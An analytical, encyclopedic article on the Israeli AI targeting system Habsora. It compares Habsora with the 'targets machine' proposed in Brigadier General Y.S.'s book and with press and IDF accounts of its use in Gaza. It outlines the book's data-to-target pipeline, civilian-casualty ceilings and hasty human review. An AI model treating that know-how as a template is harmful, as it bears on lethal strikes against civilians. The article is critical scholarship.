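# Habsora ("The Gospel") and the Targets Machine of Brigadier General Y.S.

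## The targets machine proposed in The Human-Machine Team

Habsora, Hebrew for "The Gospel", is an AI-based system that recommends targets, reportedly mostly buildings and other structures, to Israeli military intelligence staff. It became widely known in November 2023, when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it was rapidly generating bombing targets in Gaza. The Human-Machine Team, a book published two and a half years earlier by the Israeli intelligence officer Brigadier General Y.S., proposed a "targets machine" that would draw on all available data and sensors and let people and software produce targets together. Commentators have since compared Habsora to this proposal.

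### The book and its author

Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military. It intercepts communications and other electronic data, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. A target is a place, object or person that a military force has singled out for possible attack. Before anyone fires, someone has to find the target, identify it, establish its exact location and get approval. Armies do much of this work in advance and store the resulting targets, ready for attack, in a target bank. The entries become outdated as launchers move and buildings change owners.

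Brigadier General Y.S. wrote *The Human-Machine Team* (2021) in English during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington. He addressed it to commanders and managers who had to bring AI into their organisations. The book went on sale in May 2021, but the newest sources in its notes date from February 2019, so much of the text was probably written about two years before publication.

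The pen name hid the author's identity until April 2024, when The Guardian identified him as Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200. Sariel had accidentally linked the book to a private Google account in his own name, according to The New Republic's *Israeli Spy Chief Accidentally Blows Cover with Amazon Self-Publishing*, and several sources confirmed to The Guardian that he had written it. The journalist Yuval Abraham separately confirmed the commander's authorship in *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, his April 2024 report on another Israeli system, which rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group. Sariel had taken command in February 2021 and resigned in September 2024. In resigning, he conceded that the unit's intelligence had failed to overturn the military's assumptions before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to Israel Hayom's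 *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024).

Y.S. had earlier headed the northern arena in military intelligence's research division and served as intelligence officer of Central Command, which covers the West Bank. Both postings are relevant to the book's chapter on targets, which deals at length with rocket launchers in Lebanon and lone attackers who use knives or cars.

### Why the author wanted more targets

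Brigadier General Y.S. makes the argument for the targets machine in chapter 3, "Deep Defense". He begins by contrasting Israel's clear victories in 1956 and 1967 with its wars and operations of the past twenty years, which he says left a feeling of missed opportunity. He cites the official inquiry into the 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, which found that the IDF had missed a chance for a decisive victory. He adds that fifteen years of operations in Gaza had ended without definitive results.

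Y.S. has Hezbollah in mind as the enemy almost throughout The Human-Machine Team. Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets in 33 days in 2006. He says it had over 100,000 by the time of writing, and he expects it to fire thousands a day in the next war. The launchers are among homes in towns and villages, which makes them hard to find and very hard to hit without harming "countless innocent civilians".

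His answer rests on the theory that an enemy who is worse off each day than the day before will want to stop fighting as soon as possible. In his view, long-range attack once supported other forces but is now the main way to win, so making the enemy worse off each day means hitting more targets each day. But armies prepare most of their targets before a war, and the list is soon out of date once fighting starts. Hitting a particular target at a particular moment then becomes a special operation that requires many resources.

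The whole proposal depends on this theory, but the chapter offers little support for it. The author names no war that ended because one side kept losing more targets each day, and he does not attribute the victories of 1956 and 1967 to such losses. He also does not consider that the number of targets struck could keep rising while the enemy's position hardly changed. A machine that produces targets will raise that number even if the extra targets have little value.

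Brigadier General Y.S. asks the reader to imagine 80,000 relevant targets before combat and 1,500 new ones every day of the war, which is about one a minute around the clock. He offers no trial, source or calculation for these numbers. He estimates that thousands of investigators working by hand would need several years for 80,000 targets, and that within weeks or months nobody could say which were still relevant.

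Brigadier General Y.S. writes that "humans are the bottleneck" and describes four bottlenecks. The first is that people are too slow at finding new targets. The second is that they are too slow at approving them, so a faster search only lengthens the queue for approval. The third, which underlies both, is that there is more data than analysts can read. The fourth lies between the "intelligence factory" and the "fire factory", his names for the ability to manufacture targets from data and the ability to attack them at the right time with the right weapon. This last problem is partly organisational. Intelligence bodies guard their data and the air force alone holds certain weapons, so neither side can make full use of what the other has.

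Software can plausibly help with searching, sorting data and passing it on. It is less clearly suited to approval, which is slow partly because someone is supposed to think before approving.

### How the machine would find a launcher

The machine would produce what Brigadier General Y.S. calls "targets in context", which the system keeps current so that commanders know whether fighters are present and when a strike would spare civilians. An ordinary entry in a target bank gives a location, while a target in context also shows when to strike. Y.S. presents this as a way to destroy the launcher and spare the neighbours. It could be used that way, but the same knowledge would also let a commander wait until the crew had arrived. He never says which use he has in mind when he asks whether a target is manned.

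A case study in the chapter explains how to build the machine, and likens it to the software with which Facebook suggests friends. Both use data that somebody has to fill in data that they lack. The work goes in stages:

1. Staff collect data on the battlefield and the population: images, cellular data, phone contacts, social media connections. The more varied, the better.
2. They organise it so that a machine can link one kind to another. The author thinks this harder than the science, and blames many failures on it.
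3. They choose a model, a rule for turning many features (recorded facts that might be telling) into a judgement about a place. A few features are strong, such as classified information that ties something to a point on the map. Hundreds or thousands of others are weak, and count only together. A control group of targets known to be real helps to shape the model.
4. They train the model, checking it against the data and correcting it if, say, it leans too heavily on patterns in pictures.
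5. They evaluate it on data that it has not met before, and tune it again.
6. The machine begins to "suggest new places where rocket launchers may be hidden".

Brigadier General Y.S. gives three examples of weak features: being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. All of these describe people, but the machine's output is a place. In a later chapter he explains that targeting an enemy means marking the location first and then looking at the people there, while preventing terror attacks often starts from the person. The targets machine does the first kind of work, though a person's habit of changing phones could still help put a house on the list.

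For the evaluation stage, he writes that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". This is the case study's only figure for accuracy, and it is unclear what it measures. If it means that 80 per cent of the suggested places are targets, then 1,500 suggestions a day would include 300 false ones. If it means that the machine finds 80 per cent of the real launchers, the number of false suggestions could be almost anything. For example, in a hypothetical country with a million buildings, 20,000 of which hide launchers, a machine that found 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would make 16,000 correct suggestions and 19,600 wrong ones. He offers the figure as a test of whether a model is any good, and people could remove the errors afterwards, but the case study ends with the machine's suggestions and doesn't include a step for removing errors.

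Y.S. acknowledges a difficulty with the data. Machine learning needs thousands of past cases, but every war is a singular event and the enemy will try to confuse the machine. He replies that the data is not singular even if the war is, so one should build models on the data and not on the characteristics of the event. This reply is inadequate because a model trained on peacetime behaviour will be applied to a population that has stopped behaving that way. Civilians who flee a bombardment, for example, also change their address.

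### Who decides, and how fast

Brigadier General Y.S. offers assurances against the worry that a machine would be choosing what to bomb. Y.S. writes that striking the right target at the right time means "the least possible collateral damage", or harm to civilians and their property. Y.S. also says that the team of people and machines "helps monitor ethical issues" and that its decisions are "mutual decisions" that come from joint learning, not "machine decisions".

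The Human-Machine Team gives no procedure for any of this. The promise about collateral damage applies to each strike, so an army that minimizes the harm from each one but hits ten times as many targets may still kill more civilians in total. The book also does not specify what the team would monitor for or how it would respond if it found it.

*The Human-Machine Team* develops the idea of a mutual decision more fully, because it is the idea of the whole book. Machines get more out of large amounts of data, while people supply context, feelings and ethics. The book's model for the partnership is *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying in pairs, which it illustrates with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Yohanan had a study partner, Reish Lakish, who met each new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. After Reish Lakish died, a new partner gave 24 reasons why the rabbi was right, and Rabbi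 Yohanan declared that he wanted to die. A good partner, by this standard, raises objections, so an officer working with a targets machine should often reject its suggestions. The book does not specify who may refuse a target, on what grounds, or whether a refusal would be final.

The Human-Machine Team also doesn't say how long the review of each target would take. At ten minutes each, 1,500 targets a day would take 250 hours of work, or about 31 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, they would take nearly 190 reviewers. Brigadier General Y.S. insists that no number of people could produce enough targets in wartime, but a large army could find enough people to approve them. It could also speed up approval by spending less time on each target or by letting the machine's assessment replace part of the human review. Y.S. calls approval a bottleneck and promises that decisions will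 be mutual, but he does not explain how to speed up approval without reducing the human role in those decisions.

Y.S. is more definite about human review in another case study, on lone attackers, whom intelligence agencies struggle to spot because some decide to act only on the day of the attack. People set the limits and supply examples of past attackers, people and machines together work out which characteristics to look for, and the machine names suspects. Y.S. then writes, "Finally, humans check these suspects and decide how to act." His description of the targets machine includes no such sentence, although a mistake there could lead to a missile strike on a house.

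The omission does not show that he wanted machines to decide alone. Early in the book he describes machine learning as an assistant to people, and at the end of chapter 4 he asks, "Are we going to take human lives based on AI?" He also asks whether an army would attack a manned target just because machine learning had picked the time and place. He answers neither question, and the next chapter turns to data storage and computing power. He had already listed approval among the things that take too long, which weakens the possible defence that a book for managers may leave such matters to lawyers and commanders.

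### An idea or a system in use

The Human-Machine Team presents the targets machine mostly as a possibility, and nothing in it describes one that already existed. In chapter 8, Brigadier General Y.S. calls for new units to produce targets from big data, which suggests that he thought such units were missing or too few. But he describes the work on lone attackers as already under way, and credits it with helping to prevent tens of attacks a month. The worked example concerns Lebanon. The book mentions Gaza when discussing the inconclusive operations and the tunnels under the border, and Hamas only when discussing the tunnels.

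Some passages hint that such a system was already being developed. Y.S. describes an existing IDF concept, "Intelligence Centric Warfare", which aims to get intelligence to soldiers at every level, and calls the human-machine team its next generation. In the epilogue he says that many of the book's ideas "are already here" and need only move from the edge of organisations to the centre, but he doesn't say which ones. An officer writing for the public could hardly have described a secret targeting system, so his silence is weak evidence that nobody was building one.

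## What the reporting and the Israeli military said about Habsora

On 2 November 2023, nearly four weeks into the war in Gaza, the IDF's spokesperson announced that Habsora let the military use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Four weeks later, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's account of what that pace involved, *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The IDF and Abraham's sources agree on much of what Habsora does and disagree mainly about how carefully people check its suggestions.

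### Testimony from Israeli intelligence personnel

Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including military intelligence and air force staff with experience of operations in Gaza. Some described practices from earlier wars, and he does not say how many had used Habsora themselves, so it matters who made each claim.

The phrase "mass assassination factory" comes from one former intelligence officer, who said that the emphasis was on quantity and that a person would look at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Abraham does not say when the officer left, so the description may not come from first-hand experience of the war that began in October 2023.

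Another source had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, an intelligence unit that the IDF formed in 2019 to produce targets with the help of AI. This person said that staff there "work according to a checklist", don't have time to look deeply into a target, and believe that their superiors judge them by how many targets they produce. This is the report's most direct evidence about how targets were checked. It doesn't describe the software, but staff under that pressure have a reason to accept a suggestion whether or not it is good.

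Five sources said that intelligence staff know in advance how many civilians a strike on a home may kill, and that the number appears in the target's file under "collateral damage". Commanders can then set a ceiling on that number. One source said that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" authorises strikes on all targets whose files predict five or fewer civilian deaths. Raising the ceiling would therefore make many existing targets available for attack at once, with no new intelligence about any of the houses. The IDF (2024) says on its website that its procedures require a separate assessment of every strike and do not permit strikes by category.

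The ceiling has a much larger effect if the list includes junior members of Hamas. A security official who had worked on earlier operations told Abraham that the IDF did not regularly mark such people's homes then. A house marked Collateral Damage 5 would be approved only if a senior commander was known to live there. The official understood that any Hamas military operative's home now qualified.

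Abraham's sources connected this change to Habsora. Senior Hamas leaders mostly go into tunnels when a war begins, but software that can sort enormous amounts of data makes it practical to find junior members' homes. Israel estimates that Hamas has about 30,000 members, so the list of possible targets is very long. The software made the policy easier to carry out, but people decided that a junior member's home was worth bombing and how many neighbours could die.

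It is less clear that Habsora had much to do with power targets, the high-rises and public buildings that, according to the sources, the IDF struck mainly to pressure civilians. By the IDF's count, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing media reports, includes them among Habsora's outputs. But Abraham's sources described power targets as one category in a classification of everything that aircraft struck, and one source who had served in earlier offensives described people looking for high-rises with half a floor that they could link to Hamas.

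The IDF told +972 that it follows international law, attacks military targets and not civilians, and faces an enemy that places its fighters and equipment among the population. It did not answer questions about specific attacks.

### The IDF's account of human review

In its announcement of 2 November 2023, the IDF presented Habsora as fast and precise. An unnamed official promised "great damage to the enemy" and little harm to anyone else. The NPR journalist Brumfiel (2023) reports in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that, according to the IDF's post, the system makes a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on. The division can then send the target to the air force, the navy or commanders on the ground, who receive it through a phone app called Pillar of Fire.

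The IDF has also described its goal as a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's, Noah Sylvia notes in *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. A match would be strong evidence if the analyst had reached the same conclusion without seeing Habsora's, but much weaker evidence if the analyst had started from the recommendation, because agreeing would then be the quickest way to produce a match. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that officers under pressure would be tempted to "flow with the machine".

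The IDF gave more detail in response to a freedom of information request from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* summarises the reply of 18 February 2024, in which the IDF said that Habsora shows the analyst the information behind each recommendation. The IDF also said that the analyst examines the intelligence independently and that at least one other person must approve the decision. On 29 February, military lawyers added that the system's use complied fully with Israeli and international law. ACRI was not satisfied, and in April it asked the attorney general to set up an outside investigation.

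In its June 2024 statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF calls it "completely false" that Habsora and Lavender autonomously select targets. It says the systems help analysts cross-reference intelligence and cannot "select or generate targets on their own". Abraham's sources had claimed less than the IDF denies. They said that targets came out "almost automatically" and that a person looked at each one. The statement is also in tension with the IDF's earlier boast about automatic tools that produce targets, though both can be true because the IDF denies only that the systems do this "on their own".

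The statement sets out rules, but the division's former worker described how the work was done in practice. An army can require analysts to examine every suggestion thoroughly and still give them too little time to do it. Figures for how long a review takes and how many suggestions analysts reject would help settle the matter, but the IDF gives neither.

### Kochavi's machine and the number of targets

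The best-known figures come from a June 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's former chief of staff, which Ynetnews published as *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said that the IDF used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 war "this machine" produced 100 new targets a day, half of which the IDF attacked.

Kochavi was talking about the whole division when he gave these figures. In the passage that The Jewish Press (2024) quotes, he calls it "a unit comprising hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities", and then calls that unit a machine. Israel National News, covering the division's founding, likewise described an organisation that would coordinate all the units that acquire targets. Later reports often credit the figures to Habsora alone, including a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished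 by the NZ Herald, which drew on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

Kochavi's figures also imply a far larger improvement than others do. While still in office, he described a smaller improvement in a speech covered by JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’* (2022). Another more modest figure comes from a reporter's account of a briefing at the division's headquarters, in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023).

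| Source of the figure | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi's 2023 interview | 50 a year | 100 a day | about 730 times |
| Mimran, to Brumfiel | 50–100 in 300 days, by 20 officers | about 200 in 10–12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| Briefing in The Jerusalem Post | 10 in 10 days | about 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Kochavi's 2022 speech, in JNS | a year's targets in a year | the same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |

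In his interview, Kochavi compared ordinary years with days of war, when fighters reveal themselves by firing rockets and there are more targets to find. The Jerusalem Post's figures are for the same task over the same period, so their tenfold increase is probably the better measure of what the division gained, though they also came from the IDF, during a tour for a journalist.

The 2021 war suggests that little of this may be due to Habsora. At Kochavi's rate, the division would have produced 1,100 new targets in 11 days, and the IDF would have struck about 550 of them. The IDF struck 1,500 targets in all. Brumfiel, relying on press reports, attributes about 200 of these (13 per cent) to Habsora. An officer from Unit 8200, which developed Habsora, later said that data science had helped to hit 450 targets, but that figure also covers other programs.

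According to the IDF, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 190 a day in its four previous major operations in Gaza. Abraham's sources said the air force had run out of targets of military value in 2014 and 2021, and he suggests that Habsora may explain why it did not run out again in 2023.

The division's reported output is too low to explain the whole increase. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* put it at about 150 targets a day in November 2023, and The Times of Israel relayed an IDF announcement of 1,200 new targets about a week into the ground offensive, a similar rate. The division had also started the war with several thousand targets in its bank. But a senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that 90 per cent of the targets hit through the combined work of AI and staff were new ones, found and struck in real time.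 That is hard to reconcile with 150 a day unless many of the strikes did not come through the division.

Some reports credit Habsora with a role in nearly all of the IDF's strikes. The Washington Post wrote that the IDF had announced that the system helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but The Times of Israel gives 12,000 as the total number of targets struck. Nobody outside the IDF knows how many strikes began with a suggestion from Habsora.

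### How a building becomes a target

The process from data to strike can be followed in outline, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

The IDF lists the kinds of intelligence that may help identify a target: satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, sensors, captured documents and public information. It does not say which of these Habsora uses. The Post's sources described signals from drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors, which the military combined with phone numbers, social media profiles and chat groups. Much of the data went into a shared store called "the pool".

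Only anonymous testimony describes the next step. Hundreds of algorithms each search the data for something specific, and their estimates feed into Habsora, which analysts can query. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

The recommendation is the best-documented step because the IDF and the anonymous sources describe it in much the same way. The IDF said that Habsora suggests the analyst focus on "certain physical objects" that may have a military connection. The Post's sources said the output includes coordinates.

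An analyst then reviews the suggestion. The IDF says that the analyst must explore it thoroughly and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. The Post reported that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, a range that covers suggestions from both Habsora and Lavender. It also reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they would work 2,400 hours a day in total. If a tenth of that time went into reviews, each of 150 targets a day could get more than an hour and a half. Rejected suggestions also take time, and nobody has published their number. Still, the staffing figures don't show that reviews had to be hasty, and the evidence for haste comes from people who worked there.

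Five people told the Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the target bank. An operational commander later decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

That assessment can be cruder than Abraham's sources implied when they said the army knows the number of civilians in advance. A soldier told the Post about a campaign against roughly 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number thought to live there. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. An estimate for a whole district is also weak evidence of whether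 a particular building is empty.

Analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but former officials said that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish the findings of algorithms from those of people. A commander who wanted to be more careful with machine-generated targets may therefore not have known which ones they were.

The connection between the steps in any particular attack is an inference. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the IDF used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Abraham investigated several strikes, including the bombing of the Al-Taj residential building on 25 October 2023, which residents said buried about 120 people. He does not show that Habsora proposed the building as a target.

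### Habsora and Lavender

Habsora suggests places, while Lavender rates people. Human Rights Watch describes Lavender's output as a numerical score for how likely a resident of Gaza is to belong to an armed group. The IDF calls Lavender a database that organises intelligence about members of such groups, and denies that it is a list of people the army may attack.

The distinction is less clear for family homes, because a house can become a target because of who lives there. Abraham's sources said that Habsora recommended the homes of suspected operatives as targets, which means that a person or a system had already identified the suspects. The Post's account implies but does not state that Lavender's scores were among the estimates fed into Habsora. If so, Habsora could give the correct address of a man whom Lavender had wrongly identified as an operative.

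Several of the most alarming details in the reporting nevertheless concern Lavender alone, so they are not evidence of how often Habsora is wrong. One is the 10 per cent misidentification rate that +972 reported and that RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* discusses. Another is the Post's finding that the IDF cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a suspect from two pieces to one, and that soldiers sometimes checked only that the target was male.

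### Doubts about what Habsora can do

Sylvia's RUSI commentary contains the most detailed argument that early reports exaggerated Habsora. A system that really created targets would have to take in data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, combine it with existing records, write a usable target profile and estimate civilian casualties. Sylvia thinks it unlikely that even the IDF had such a system, and less likely still that commanders would trust it in combat. If they insisted on several human checks, they would lose much of the time the system saved. Sylvia thinks software probably picks out patterns and areas of interest, and people then create the target.

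This argument is convincing about autonomy, and the IDF's later statement describes much the same division of labour, but the argument is weaker about sophistication. If the Post's sources are right, hundreds of narrow programs do parts of the work and Habsora combines their results, so no single model has to do everything on Sylvia's list. Sylvia also doubted that commanders would trust a system that reportedly gave no reasons for its choices, but the IDF told the civil rights association that Habsora shows analysts its sources.

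Sylvia's doubt does not make the IDF less responsible for the deaths either. The commentary concludes that people generated, approved and struck every target, knowing full well what they were doing. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued similarly in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules.

More recent work supports this picture of software that assists a large staff. Sylvia's article for the Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025) treats Habsora and Lavender as tools that help combine intelligence for target profiles. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* relays a New York Times report, based on interviews with nine Israeli and American officials, that Israel had used AI to draw up lists of potential targets for airstrikes. According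 to Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, military intelligence added staff to its targeting teams, and the number of possible targets rose by hundreds of per cent after the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025.

The type of model Habsora uses is still uncertain. Human Rights Watch thinks it is likely positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program learns from confirmed examples and then looks for similar cases in a large set of unlabelled data. Its main evidence is a 2023 presentation in which a Unit 8200 officer described this method in a tool for finding people, so it is a guess that the method is also used for buildings.

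A detail from 2021 fits that guess. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that the AI had plenty of data on confirmed targets but little on places that analysts had considered and rejected, because the IDF had not kept it. Positive-unlabelled learning is designed for cases where such negative examples are missing. But a model trained with few rejected cases may not reliably distinguish a rocket store from an ordinary warehouse that resembles one. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since fixed the problem.

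Habsora has no public error rate. The IDF says its tools make mistakes less likely, but it has published no test results, and Omand noted that it had not given outsiders independent access. To check the claim, outsiders would need a sample of Habsora's suggestions, including the ones analysts rejected, and reliable evidence of what was at each site.

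## How commentators compared the book with Habsora, and how closely the two match

Amos Harel, the military correspondent of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, likened the book to the IDF's own plans before the war in Gaza began. The novelist Arnon Grunberg quotes Harel's review at length in *Synergy*, a post on his blog. Harel wrote that Brigadier General Y.S., like "Chief of Staff Aviv Kochavi", describes a "targets machine" as a "game changer" that could bring Israel victory in a war. Kochavi stepped down as chief of staff in January 2023, so the review came out at least eight months before the war. Harel also identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, more than a year before The Guardian published his name.

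Harel was comparing the ideas of two officers, Kochavi and Y.S., and their wording is close. In the 2022 speech that JNS covered, Kochavi described connecting "all of our existing advanced sensors and sources" to AI. Y.S. wanted a machine "based on all the data and sensors in the field". Kochavi later called the Targets Administrative Division, which had hundreds of people working with AI, a "machine". The division is arguably closer to the book's targets machine than Habsora is, because Y.S. also meant a team of people and software.

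### How the comparison spread

The November 2023 +972 Magazine report that made Habsora widely known does not discuss the book. Reporting on Gaza first discussed the book the following April, when Abraham (2024) opened *‘Lavender’* with Y.S.'s proposal for a machine that could generate thousands of targets in the heat of a war, and wrote that such a machine "actually exists". He meant Lavender, and he described The Gospel as a separate system that marks buildings.

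Lavender learns the characteristics of known operatives and then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Y.S.'s model uses much the same method, but it suggests places instead of rating individuals. Abraham uses Lavender's terms when he writes that the book's sample features, such as changing phones every few months, can raise "an individual's rating". He took those features from the book, so they are not evidence of which features Lavender uses. The book's separate case study on lone attackers, in which a machine identifies suspects and people check them, is a closer precedent for Lavender.

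Other writers soon stopped distinguishing clearly between the book and the software. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* (2024) presents removing the "human bottleneck" as the idea behind Lavender. The phrase comes from Y.S., who was writing about a hypothetical war in Lebanon.

The Conversation added Habsora to the comparison the same month. Its article lists Israel's 2021 "AI war" with Hamas, the book published that year, and then Habsora and Lavender. The order suggests a development from one to the next, but the article does not claim that the book caused anything. It describes the book only as a vision of "AI-powered warfare", which would cover many military systems.

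The strongest claim comes from Sharma (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, a commentary in the Indian Journal of Defence Studies. He treats the book as a blueprint, writing that the IDF's AI systems in Gaza were "emulating what is prescribed in the book". For this he cites The Guardian's article on the identity of the book's author, not an IDF document or anyone who built the systems. He names Lavender as the book's real-world manifestation and discusses The Gospel separately, as another contentious system.

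Sharma argues that Lavender failed to deliver the precision that human-machine synergy was supposed to bring. This fits poorly with his claim of emulation, because Y.S.'s ideal partner raises objections, and an officer who approves whatever the software proposes adds almost nothing. If the reports about Lavender are right, the IDF built something like the machine in the book without the human-machine partnership that was the book's main idea.

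Later material has not settled which system the book resembles. The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald links the author directly to Habsora, but through his work at Unit 8200 rather than the book's likeness to the system. At least one polemic from early 2026 treats the book as a doctrine for war without human decision-makers. This reverses Y.S.'s argument that machines need people because they lack context, feelings and ethics.

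ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* (2026) covers newer software that comes nearer to the book's main example. The IDF has used "AI agents", programs that carry out complex tasks alongside human operators, to detect missile launchers during the fighting in Iran and Lebanon. Officials said that operations on this scale would be impossible without human-machine integration. This is the enemy, the weapon and almost the vocabulary of Y.S.'s chapter, but the match is with these agents and says little about Habsora in Gaza.

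### A point-by-point comparison

The table compares the book with Habsora alone where the evidence allows. The figure for scale covers the output of the whole division, because nobody has published Habsora's own output for the 2023 war.

| | The book | Habsora, as reported | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem addressed | People are too slow to find and approve targets or to read all the data | More data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could process | Close |
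| Scale | 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones a day | About 150 new targets a day from the whole division | Same ambition, a tenth of the daily rate |
| Kind of target | Mainly Hezbollah's hidden rocket launchers | Tunnels and rockets, according to the Post; also suspected operatives' homes, according to +972 | Partial |
| Timing | When a strike would spare civilians | When the suspect enters his home, according to +972 | Similar knowledge, different use |
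| Civilian harm | The least possible | Minimal, according to the IDF; foreseen and accepted, according to +972 | Close to the IDF's promise, far from the testimony |
| Human role | "Mutual decisions", with no procedure | Human approval of every target, but quick checks according to former staff | Close in principle, disputed in practice |

The kind of target affects every row below it in the table. A rocket launcher is a weapon wherever it stands, and destroying an unmanned one need not kill anybody. But intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in most cases no military activity took place in the family homes, so even a correct suggestion to strike a home may lead to the deaths of the suspect's children.

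The Post's and +972's accounts of what Habsora finds are compatible. The Post's sources described algorithms that produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and +972's sources listed homes "among other things". Habsora would match the book much more closely if most of its suggestions were launchers and tunnels than if most were homes, but nobody has published the proportions.

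Timing is the hardest test of the book's idea of targets in context. Former intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the military attacks a suspect's home when he enters it. Like the book's idea, this requires up-to-date knowledge of who is where, but the family is often also at home at the moment that suits the attacker. Abraham later reported that a separate program, Where's Daddy?, tracked suspects marked by Lavender and alerted the army when they came home, usually at night.

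The knowledge was also sometimes out of date. Abraham reported that bombs sometimes hit a house after the suspect had left, because officers had not checked in real time. On 10 October 2023 an airstrike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. There is no evidence that Habsora proposed the building, but targets in context were supposed to prevent this failure.

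Another source said that officers often saved time by striking on the basis of a "wide cellular pinpointing" of the target, and that these strikes killed civilians. The closest match to Y.S.'s idea in the reporting is the software that showed a green light for emptier buildings, though its estimates were crude.

The evidence for the mismatch on civilian harm includes statements by named Israeli officers as well as anonymous testimony. On 9 October 2023 the IDF's spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that every attack had a legitimate military target, but also that aircraft had attacked entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". These statements are about the bombing in general, but they are hard to reconcile with the book's promise or with the IDF's later claim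 that Habsora caused minimal harm to non-combatants.

### Targets produced and targets attacked

At the book's rates, a 35-day war would involve 132,500 targets (80,000 + 35 × 1,500). The IDF reported attacking 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or about 430 a day. Y.S. counted targets produced and the IDF counted targets attacked, so the 11 per cent ratio between the totals doesn't show how close the IDF came to the book's goal.

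A target that analysts produce may never be attacked, because it may go out of date, a lawyer may reject it, or commanders may keep it for later. The number of attacks also depends on the supply of aircraft, bombs and crews. Some attacks don't start in the target bank. A former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that ground troops can now call in a target and have the most suitable weapon strike it a short time later.

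The same officer said that on some days there were 400 new targets and the military hit half of them the same day. Kochavi gave the same fraction for 2021. Attacking half of the book's 1,500 new daily targets would mean 750 a day, or 26,250 in 35 days, not counting the 80,000 prepared in advance. The IDF's 430 a day is more than half that rate.

Production was much further behind, as the division's reported 150 new targets a day is a tenth of the book's 1,500, and even the officer's 400 is only about a quarter. Y.S. chose his numbers for Lebanon, which is far larger than Gaza, and for Hezbollah's huge stock of rockets, so the gap doesn't mean that the division fell short of a plan. The reported figure closest to his "tens of thousands" is from Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer who used Lavender told Abraham that this number kept changing as the army changed the rating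 at which it counted someone as a Hamas operative.

The pace of strikes also slowed, whereas Y.S.'s theory of victory calls for hitting more targets day after day. Brumfiel reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. That leaves about 7,000 for the 34 days after the IDF's earlier count. A week of that period was a truce, so the rate was roughly 260 targets per day of fighting, about 40 per cent lower than before.

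The intense start also did not bring the early end that Y.S. expected from this kind of pressure. Two weeks into the bombing, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military arm did not appear to have suffered significant harm, and the war went on for almost two years after that. A defender of the theory could reply that the rate should have kept rising. Many of the targets may also have mattered little to Hamas. One of Abraham's sources called the junior operatives that Lavender marked "garbage targets".

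### Why the volume matches and the restraint does not

One explanation is that the IDF's practice departed from the safeguards in the book. Brigadier General Y.S.'s chapter does not recommend bombing junior fighters in their homes or raising the number of civilians a strike is allowed to kill. One source told +972 Magazine that the IDF was acting contrary to its past protocol, and another said that commanders had relaxed the criteria significantly after 7 October.

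The 2021 war supports this explanation. The division and Habsora were already operating, but the IDF struck only nine power targets, all high-rises, and its protocol required such buildings to be empty. In 2023 it struck more than a thousand power targets in five days, some without warning the people inside. Much of the technology was the same, so technology alone cannot explain the change in how the IDF treated civilians.

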